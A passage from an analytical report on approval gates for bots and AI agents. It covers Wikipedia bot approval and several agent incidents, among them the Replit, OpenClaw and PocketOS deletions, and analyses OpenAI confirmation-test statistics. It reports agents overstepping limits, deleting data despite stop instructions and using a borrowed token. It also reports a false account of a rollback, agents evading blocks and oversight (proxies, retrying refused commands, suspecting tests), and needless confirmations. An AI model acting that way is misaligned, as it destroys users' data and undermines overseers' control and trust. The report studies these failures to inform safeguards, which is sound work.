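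Another operator, usernamekiran, later obtained approval for this job with a bot called KiranBOT. In March 2025 usernamekiran applied to run it on many more language editions, and described how it works in Meta-Wiki's *Steward requests/Bot status*:

1. The bot goes through recent changes, looking for AMP links.
2. When it finds one, it looks up the original address in a database.
3. If the address is there, the bot replaces the link.
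4. If not, the bot adds the link to a log. About once a week the operator processes the log and adds the missing addresses to the database.

The bot had "quite a few errors" in its early days, according to usernamekiran, who said they had since been resolved. The application doesn't describe the errors or indicate whether the trial caught them or they appeared only after approval.

By asking why step 4 was partly manual, a reviewer uncovered a problem that good trial edits would not have revealed. Websites had been refusing the bot's automated requests from Wikimedia's servers, so usernamekiran had moved that step to a personal computer whose internet address changes. The reviewer suggested fixing the cause of the refusals and noted that the links to the bot's source code no longer worked, but still supported the application.

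A bot's success in one language is also limited evidence that it will work in another. Before starting on a new edition, usernamekiran has to find out what that edition's citation templates call the field for an archived link. A bot that didn't recognise the local name could presumably change links it should have left alone, even after a perfect trial in English.

### What fifty edits can show

A trial of 50 edits has the same limit as a seller's early checks of 3Dsellers' price suggestions, in that rare errors will probably slip through. If a bot gets a share p of its edits wrong, and the trial edits are a random sample, the chance that the trial contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^50. For an illustrative run of 200,000 pages, this gives:

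| Share of edits that are wrong | Chance that the trial contains an error | Wrong edits in the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 39% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 200 |

These chances are optimistic because somebody also has to recognise the error, and the operator, who is responsible for reviewing the trial, may overlook the same cases that the code fails to handle. The trial would need about 3,000 edits to have a 95% chance of including an error that affects one edit in a thousand, and few volunteers would want to check that many.

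The speed limit reduces the number of edits to repair when an error isn't caught during approval. At 20 edits a minute, the full run would take almost seven days. If an editor noticed a problem and an administrator blocked the bot after six hours, it would have made 7,200 edits. With an error rate of 1%, about 72 of them would need repair, compared with 2,000 after the full run.

A trial would have worked well for the lamp seller, whose agent misplaced the decimal point in 300 of 4,000 prices. Fifty listings chosen at random would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of these errors. But on average, nearly four products would have been on sale at a tenth of their price during the trial. Trials on live data do little harm on Wikipedia mainly because editors can easily reverse a bad edit, while the seller couldn't undo customers' orders as easily.

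### Evidence that the gate prevents damage

Test edits can reveal a bot's mistakes before it repeats them across a site. In February 2025 a steward, one of the users who manage account rights across Wikimedia's projects, asked the operator of UddhritiBot to make test edits. The bot was meant to move unreferenced quotations into a separate section on the Assamese Wikiquote. Several edits looked fine to the steward, but several others looked wrong, and the steward left the decision to a colleague.

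These cases don't measure how much harm approval prevents. A bot that the group refuses never makes its planned edits, so nobody knows how much damage it would have done. Comparing approved bots with unapproved ones wouldn't give a reliable estimate either, because careful operators are probably more likely to apply, and editors only know about the unapproved bots they have caught. Reverts and blocks also reduce the damage, whether or not a bot had approval.

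Farda-Sarbas and colleagues suggest that later studies could link approved tasks to what the bots then did. Wikipedia's public edit histories should make this feasible. A researcher could count how often editors reverted each bot's work during its trial and in the year after approval, which would at least show what trials miss. Tasks approved without a trial would be a poor comparison group. The Bot Approvals Group waives trials for the simplest tasks and most trusted operators, so these bots would probably make fewer mistakes anyway.

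### Agents that did not apply

The approval system depends on operators applying. In July 2023, an editor asked on Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group talk page whether anyone had ever applied under the rules on bot-like editing and mass page creation, and believed that nobody had. Those rules cover people who edit with semi-automated tools as well as bots. An operator can run a bot without applying until somebody notices, as Arjunaraocbot's operator did.

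In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. ForkLog reports that the editor Ilyas Lebleu blocked the account for breaking the rule against unapproved bots.

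Gizmodo quoted a later post on the agent's blog: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair." According to the blog, the agent had been told to edit Wikipedia but chose the articles itself and made its changes without human approval.

An application would probably have failed. "Write articles on subjects the agent finds interesting" is at least as open-ended as the task the group refused in 2024. Writing an article also takes far more judgement than correcting spelling, which unsupervised bots generally may not do. A trial wouldn't have helped much, because a sound article on one subject is weak evidence about the agent's next article on another. Trials are more informative for tasks like replacing AMP links, where fifty replacements are decent evidence about the next fifty.

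Editors also tried to stop the agent with a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude. The agent stopped posting the first time, but the string failed when an editor tried it again about a week later. One editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code in between. The block was more dependable because Wikipedia controls it. The blocked agent could still post on its own talk page, where it posted complaints about the editors' conduct until editors removed that permission too.

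IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) makes the episode sound more destructive than it seems to have been. The Wikipedian judged that the agent caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia, and described one of its articles as a competent summary. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can bypass bot approval, but weak evidence about how much harm follows.

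On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Editors blocked this account too.

Some editors argued that the rule on bot-like editing already covered AI agents, while others replied that an agent can work at a human pace and volume. The policy requires approval for a bot's logged actions at any speed, but editors are unlikely to notice a slow agent that doesn't disclose what it is. Lebleu told reporters that the community had been lucky with TomWikiAssist because it operated openly, and that other agents have reason to hide. The block gives them another reason, since an agent that admits it lacks approval can expect to lose its account. Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves has the same weakness.

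### Rules on AI-generated text

The community has also restricted AI-generated text, whoever submits it. Willison (2025) quotes a guideline of 24 November 2025 against using large language models to generate new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, editors prohibited using these models to generate or rewrite any article content, with some exceptions. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes months of debate before the decision, so TomWikiAssist can't have been the main cause. But *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, meant it to address agents as well as people.

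One exception lets editors use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Each edit gets human approval, but from the same editor who wants the change, and other editors can't tell from the page how carefully that editor reviewed it.

Wikipedia has since added automatic checks. An edit filter has checked for possible AI-generated text since December 2025, and since September 2026 the visual editor has warned people who paste in text carrying a chatbot's metadata. The warning may make a hurried person stop and read, but it would not affect an agent that submits edits through Wikipedia's API, because such an agent never opens the visual editor.

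## Replit, Railway and an email inbox: deletions that no gate stopped

Wikipedia's editors can revert whatever an unapproved bot does, but businesses often lack that protection for their own data. In three well-known incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted two companies' live databases and hundreds of a researcher's emails, and no approval gate stopped them. In two of the incidents, the user had told the agent to ask first. In the third, the agent found an access token that its user had created for another job, and the hosting service accepted it.

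Three incidents can show how this kind of harm happens, but not how often. They are well known because the victims' posts spread widely, while users who had no trouble had little reason to post, as with Meta's account bans. Most of the details come from the victims and the companies involved, who disagree on several points.

### Replit: a database deleted during a code freeze

Replit is a service on which people build and host apps by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app with a database of executives and companies. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the database after nine days of work. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent's instructions also included "always show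 all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

After running some database queries that returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data and deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. At the time, Replit used one database for test and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Permission to change test data therefore also let the agent destroy live data, and Replit had no separate check on destructive commands. SaaStr adds that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin's freeze existed only in his conversation with the agent.

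The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's later post reporting that "the rollback did work", and The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that a rollback covers database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which is consistent with his post if he started the rollback himself. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists "permanent data loss", but its summary is AI-generated, and Lemkin is the better authority on whether his data came back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

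### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. The most important change was to give each app separate databases for development and production (the live service). Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that a beta version was already available.

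According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can currently change the development database but can only read a copy of the production one. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags any change to the database's structure that could remove live data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves them.

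Separate databases would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss, because the agent's commands would have run on test data. This protection works even if the agent ignores every instruction and the user reads nothing. The approval step at publishing also helps, but a user can still make a mistake there. For example, if they rename a column and don't confirm that the change is a rename, Replit drops the column's data.

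Replit also improved its rollback system, which makes a loss recoverable but doesn't prevent it. A third change, a planning-only mode, lets users discuss ideas with the agent without letting it modify anything. This mode might have prevented the deletion if Lemkin had switched it on for the freeze, though SaaStr doubts that it truly enforces a freeze.

Some users disliked the separation. In *Go back to unified Database*, Replit user ericgurr asks how to return to a single database, because the agent can no longer correct errors in the live data. The separation covers only databases that Replit manages. If users connect an app to another company's database by storing its password in the app's settings, an agent that can read the password could presumably change live data there.

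### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave OpenClaw access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and can control by sending it messages. Goldman (2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In her post, reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says her instruction included the words "don't action until I tell you to".

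The agent started deleting anyway. Willison describes a screenshot in which it runs a command labelled "Nuclear option", meant to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She ran to the Mac mini hosting it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

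The agent had permission to change the mailbox, and nothing in the screenshot suggests that the mail service asked Yue to confirm the deletions. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports "hundreds", and Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox. Goldman's claim is probably an exaggeration, since the command spared recent mail and Yue interrupted it. None of these accounts mentions whether she got the emails back, but she may well have, because Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days.

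Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier text to let the agent continue, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that nobody has published the session logs, and that Yue had also encouraged the agent to be proactive, which may have contributed.

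A longer trial can catch a Wikipedia bot's rare errors, but if Yue is right, more weeks of testing on the small inbox would not have revealed her agent's failure. The agent failed under a condition that the small inbox never produced, so she would have needed a test inbox as large as the real one.

OpenClaw (2026) soon expanded the list of phrases that stop the agent. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, recognises "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact words "do not do that". Her message "Stop don't do anything" might still not stop it, because a stop phrase has to be the whole message. With the new list, the agent would probably have stopped at 6:01, two minutes before her last message. This would have limited the damage, but the agent would already have deleted some emails.

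Read-only access would have been the simplest way to prevent the loss. Yue had asked only for suggestions, and the agent didn't need write access to make them. If she had wanted it to carry out the deletions later, a program outside the model could have held each delete command until she approved it. Compaction wouldn't have affected the approval rule, because it would have been in the program's settings and not in the conversation.

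### PocketOS: one call to Railway

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data on Railway, a hosting service. Its founder gave his account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The sequence was as follows:

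1. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is meant for testing, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.
2. It looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`.
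4. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. The volume's backups went with it.

The deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop it by typing. Yue had a few minutes to stop her agent.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway eventually recovered the data, "apparently in full", and quotes Crane's post of 27 April confirming this. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than Crane's first post suggests, but his customers had already had to run their businesses without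 their records.

Accounts of the backups are hard to reconcile. Crane wrote that Railway stores a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deletes them too. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. But in a support thread from that spring, *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer that "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes." Both of Railway's statements could be true if the offsite copies are for its own emergencies and customers can't count on getting them. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and advises customers to keep a copy elsewhere.

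### Written rules and enforced checks

Crane had given the agent written rules. When he asked it afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. Replit's agent had already given Lemkin a confident but false account of its own rollback.

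The reply is more useful for the rule it quotes, which forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and `volumeDelete` isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover what the agent did. A careful employee would have seen that the same reasoning applied to a database. The case shows how much an instruction depends on the model's reading of it, even when the model still has the text.

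The other two agents had instructions that clearly applied. Lemkin's agent had received the warning eleven times, and another would probably have made little difference. Yue's had apparently lost the instruction. In both cases, a requirement for human approval, enforced outside the model, would have stopped the commands. Crane draws the same conclusion about a vendor's instructions to its agent, calling them "advisory, not enforcing".

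An AI client can enforce a check, but only if the check works and the user has switched it on. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also says a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in December 2025 in the mode meant to keep the agent from changing anything before the user approves. He doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask him before it ran terminal commands. If it wasn't, turning that setting on might have prevented the deletion.

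An approval prompt might also have failed, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers beginning "3d2c42fb". Crane would have had to recognise this as his production database, or at least wonder why an agent working on staging was trying to delete anything. A prompt that read "Delete the production database and its backups?" would have been much harder to approve by mistake, and Railway was better placed than Cursor to show it.

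Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion and let them review a batch of changes before deploying them. The agent used the API, which had neither protection. It sent a command that the API openly accepted, though Abdelwahab complains that it "skipped past" Railway's safeguards.

### Why a valid token is not approval

Abdelwahab says Railway's API has always handled changes, or mutations, this way: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs." This is reasonable for an ordinary deployment script, because a person decided what it should delete when they wrote it, and the token only has to show that the script may use the account.

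When an agent writes the command, no person has decided to delete the data. Nobody at PocketOS wanted this volume deleted, and the token showed only that the company had once authorised someone to use its account. Railway's server had no way to detect the problem, because a request from an agent with a stolen or borrowed token looks the same as one from a script.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available, to the whole account, and that narrower types existed, though he conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* partly supports him. An account token reaches everything, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches a single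 environment within one project.

These types differ in where a token works, but not in what it can do there. With a token limited to staging, the agent couldn't have deleted production data. But PocketOS needed this token to manage domains, and a company's customer-facing domains usually belong to its production environment. If PocketOS's did, even the narrowest token that could do the job might have allowed the deletion. Crane is therefore right about the main gap. He needed a token that could change domains and nothing else, and Railway apparently didn't offer one. Railway now tells developers to choose the narrowest token that does the job, which is good advice but doesn't fill that gap.

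Crane also wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, wouldn't achieve this, because an agent can type the name too. Approval by text message would be much stronger. Email would be a poor choice for someone like Yue, whose agent could read her inbox. An approval request sent through a channel the agent couldn't access would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because Crane would have received an unexpected request on a Friday afternoon to approve deleting a database.

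Railway instead encourages agents to connect through its MCP server, which keeps no long-lived token on the user's computer and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab claims that because the server has a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim was more plausible for an early version, which Railway deliberately built without deletion tools. The current server includes `accept-deploy`, a tool that applies a batch of waiting changes. Railway marks it as destructive and expects the AI client to ask for confirmation, but a client can ignore that marking, which could let an agent approve changes that Railway had held for a person to review.

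### Delay instead of approval

Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion mainly by making volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, the same as those deleted on the website. It announced this change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Railway also delayed deleting the backups. When a customer deletes a volume, Railway emails them a restoration link, according to a support reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026).

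This would have made PocketOS's loss recoverable, though the company's software would presumably still have stopped working when the volume disappeared. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a restoration link could have ended the disruption that afternoon instead of days later. In the earlier formula, a delay lowers the average loss from a harmful action but does not change the share of harmful actions that a person stops.

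Delaying deletions also causes little inconvenience. Few people need a volume deleted immediately, and nobody has to review the correct deletions. But a delay is a bad fit for most other consequential actions. Holding the lamp seller's price changes for 48 hours, for example, would make repricing nearly useless.

The weakness of a delay is that the deletion becomes final if nobody objects, just as Amazon's suggestions to brand owners take effect if nobody responds. Suppose that at 5 p.m. on a Friday an agent deletes a volume that only the accounts department uses. The window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Replit allows seven days to recover a removed production database, which would cover the weekend. Recovery can also fail within the window. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway customer describes failing to get data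 back from a deleted volume, though it held only development data.

Railway's delay applies to deleting whole volumes, so it would not help if an agent emptied the tables inside a database. Railway's point-in-time recovery can return a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but the customer has to enable it beforehand.

A delay can nevertheless catch a mistake that approval would miss. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer found that a database had two volumes attached and wouldn't start. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) recounts that the customer deleted one of them with the same `volumeDelete` command, and that it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the API bypassed the website's 48-hour safeguard. Two more days to discover the mistake would have helped, but an approval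 request probably would not, since the customer meant to delete a volume and believed this was the right one.

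## OpenAI: how often an agent asks before a consequential action

Lemkin and Yue had both told their agents to ask first, and neither agent did. Two incidents can't show how often agents fail to ask, but OpenAI has been testing this since January 2025, when it released Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf. In these tests, OpenAI's agents have asked about 91% to 94% of the time when they were supposed to, and almost always before a purchase. The figures are a good guide to how often the agents ask when they should, but they don't measure whether the person asked notices a mistake.

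### When Operator asks, and when it refuses

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a document on the Operator agent's safety tests, explains how OpenAI decided which actions need the user's approval. OpenAI rated users' goals, and the steps towards them, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. If a user wants new shoes, Operator can search for them and go to the checkout page without asking, but it should ask before completing the purchase. It should also ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

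Operator asks for approval after it has done the reversible part of the work. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user wants to send an email requesting a password reset. Operator drafts the email, leaves it on the screen and asks whether to send it, so the user can judge the actual email instead of a plan for one.

On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator also uses "watch mode", which pauses the agent whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Operator is meant to refuse some tasks altogether, including banking transactions and buying or selling stocks. In a test on artificial examples, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse.

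Watch mode is built into the product, so it works even if the model makes a mistake, though a user can keep the page open without reading it. Confirmations depend on the model, which OpenAI trained to stop and ask. For the next version, OpenAI (2025) added training data on when the model should ask for confirmation and when it should refuse. OpenAI doesn't describe anything that would block the "Place order" button if the model failed to ask.

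### Thirteen errors in a hundred tasks

To find out how much harm there was to prevent, OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts. These resembled tasks that OpenAI expected users to want, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe:

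- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed email labels in bulk, in two separate cases.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

The five serious errors were out of all 100 tasks, including the many that went well. Even if the prompts were a random sample of real use, so few tasks would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. The prompts weren't random, because Operator had no users yet and OpenAI had to guess what people would ask for.

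OpenAI states that confirmations "reduced the risk by approximately 90%", but it doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure. It may have assumed that a user who sees a mistake will always stop it. That's reasonable for the misaddressed email, if the question names the recipient and the user reads it. It's less reasonable for another of OpenAI's examples, in which Operator reports that it has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them. If it had selected the wrong emails, the question would be the same, and the user would have to spot the mistake on the screen.

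### What 92% of 607 tasks means

OpenAI then tested how often the finished product, Operator, asked for confirmation. Across 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action, it asked in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. If every task counted equally, it failed to ask in about 49 of them.

Unlike the first denominator, this one consists of tasks in which OpenAI's policy called for a question, whether or not the agent was making a mistake. Coverage counts only harmful actions, so the two rates are equal only if the agent is as likely to ask when it is wrong as when it is right.

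There is some reason to doubt that. If an agent mistakes a "Send" button for "Save draft", the same mistake causes both the error and the failure to ask about it. The test also leaves out any harmful action that the policy doesn't cover. If the policy didn't require Operator to ask before setting a reminder, for example, Operator could score 100% and still set the medication reminder for the wrong day. However, later tests suggest that the agent asks more reliably about the most damaging actions.

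The 90% estimate also looks optimistic given the 92% figure. If the agent asked about 92% of the risk, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were shown for confirmations to catch 90% of the risk. Even if the agent always asked, users would have to catch 90%.

### ChatGPT agent and the first change in scores

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on its o3 reasoning model and reran the same test. OpenAI reported that the score rose from 92% to 94% and that the new model asked before every financial transaction in the test.

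In July it released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with research tools and a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a score of 91.0% for the new agent. It also reports lower scores than before for the two Operator models, 90.8% for the original and 92.1% for the o3 version. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop. It may have changed the test, the grading or the models. Sampling error on 607 tasks is about two percentage points either way, so the differences among these three agents are too small to mean much.

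OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were grading errors. In separate tests of the more serious actions, ChatGPT agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of permission changes (on shared documents, for example) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The permissions result is encouraging for account-level harm, since changing who has access is one of the actions that Google Ads sends to a second administrator.

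However, ChatGPT agent refused a smaller share of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, than the two versions of Operator did (89%, compared with 92% and 98%). An agent that wrongly accepts such a task may still ask for confirmation before completing it, and that request is then the last safeguard.

### A written policy and a new test

Until March 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI now trains the model to follow a policy written in the model's instructions. OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions, and a developer who builds on the model can add others. The lamp seller's developer could therefore tell the agent to ask before changing more than 50 prices at once, which isn't among OpenAI's examples of risky actions.

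OpenAI can also correct a written policy quickly, without retraining the model. But the approval gate is still an instruction to the model. It is better than the instructions Lemkin typed in capital letters mainly because OpenAI has trained the model to follow it and measured how often the model does.

OpenAI introduced a new version of the test at the same time, so the scores below can't be compared with those from 2025. It also ran the new test on some older models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) continue the series to July 2026. Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6.

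| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The general score has barely changed, although the models became much more capable over this period. The score on financial transactions fell from 100% to 98%, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, and if there were only 50, the difference could be a single task. A real drop would matter, because the agent would complete one transaction in fifty without asking first.

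### Whether the agent recognises a risky action

An agent's confirmation score can stay stable while its behavior changes elsewhere. OpenAI found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 rarely went beyond what the user wanted, such as by taking actions nobody had asked for, but it was more likely to do so than GPT-5.5. In a test of whether coding agents avoid overwriting a user's changes, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI planted the conflicting changes, so agents would presumably do better in ordinary work. Still, it seems harder for an agent to notice that it is about to destroy someone's work than that it is about to pay for something.

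Pochampally's independent test found a gap between judging an action and carrying it out, which also suggests that a model may identify a risky action in a quiz but still fail to stop for it. The test had better results with explicit written rules, which supports OpenAI's decision to write its policy down.

### Harm with and without the policy

OpenAI measured the effect of removing GPT-6 Astra's confirmation policy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tasks in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. OpenAI made them difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the agent caused harm.

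| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

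Sol's rate for transactions is higher than its overall rate, so OpenAI must have calculated the transaction rate over a smaller set of tasks, presumably those in which the agent could buy something.

The policy cut Sol's harmful outcomes by 57% and its unauthorised transactions by 81%. It reduced data leaks much less. There is an obvious moment to stop and ask before a purchase, but an agent can include confidential figures in a message it otherwise has good reason to send.

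The policy reduced Astra's overall rate only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%. The rate was already low without the policy, and the remaining mistakes were probably actions Astra failed to identify as risky, in which case a rule about asking wouldn't prevent them.

Sol asked for confirmation before 98% of financial transactions in the July test, but with the policy in place it still made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of these harder cases. An agent that follows the policy almost perfectly on straightforward purchases can be much less reliable when it isn't clear what the user has authorised.

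These measurements are better than the 90% estimate because OpenAI counted outcomes, but they may share its main assumption, that the user never approves a mistake. OpenAI doesn't explain who answers when the agent asks, and if it scored every pause as safe, the results depend on that assumption. The models may also behave better in tests than in real use. In 8.83% of tasks in a separate simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested.

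OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with Anthropic's on a computer-use benchmark run without confirmations or automatic review. Astra caused harm in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably favours Astra, because OpenAI used this benchmark while training the model.

### A second model as the reviewer

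OpenAI's coding product, Codex, also has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. OpenAI reports that Sol's rate on the computer-use benchmark fell from 22.0% to 4.3% with Auto-review. Auto-review may therefore prevent more harm than the confirmation policy, though the two sets of tests had different starting rates and may not be comparable.

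OpenAI also tested what models do just after Auto-review blocks an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by sending a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in a badly configured reviewer. Astra never tried to get around a refusal. An agent could also respond to a person's refusal by rewording its request and asking again.

Long-running agents make this harder. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously, follow up on work by email, text message and Slack, and have their own confirmation policy. In one test, OpenAI gave a dot a series of tasks and often changed what it was allowed to do between them, without announcing the change. The dot moderately overstepped its authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. In a separate test, dots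 responded correctly in all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed their permissions midway. A user who narrows an agent's authority should therefore tell the agent about the change.

### Needless questions

An agent that asked before every click would score 100% on OpenAI's confirmation test. OpenAI does not publish the share of the agent's questions that were necessary, known as precision, so readers can't tell from the scores whether the agent asks too often. It does publish precision for the monitor that watches Operator's screen for prompt injections. OpenAI reports that the monitor caught 99% of 77 attempted attacks with 90% precision, and raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. OpenAI also measures needless refusals, which fell from 30% with the first Operator to 13% with the second.

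The omission matters because most of an agent's actions are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent should ask before 100 of its 1,000 actions. At 92% recall, it asks before 92 of them. If it also asks before 10% of the other 900, the user gets 182 questions, 90 of them needless.

Early reports said Operator asked for approval often, sometimes several times in one task. Even a question that the policy requires can seem pointless. In OpenAI's email-deletion example, the user had just told Operator to delete everything under a particular label, so asking for confirmation is useful only if the agent might have selected the wrong emails.

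OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and classes this as a form of deception. But a chatbot that keeps offering to start work is a different problem from an agent that asks for approval too often at a checkout.

OpenAI now tries to make asking less disruptive. According to OpenAI, Astra can ask a question in Codex and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes a sensible assumption on minor matters but waits on consequential ones. ChatGPT agent can also go ahead without an answer in some cases, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. This approach is sensible, but the model has to judge which decisions are consequential, and if it mistakes a consequential decision for a minor one, it will act without the user's approval.

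### The same coverage with two kinds of user

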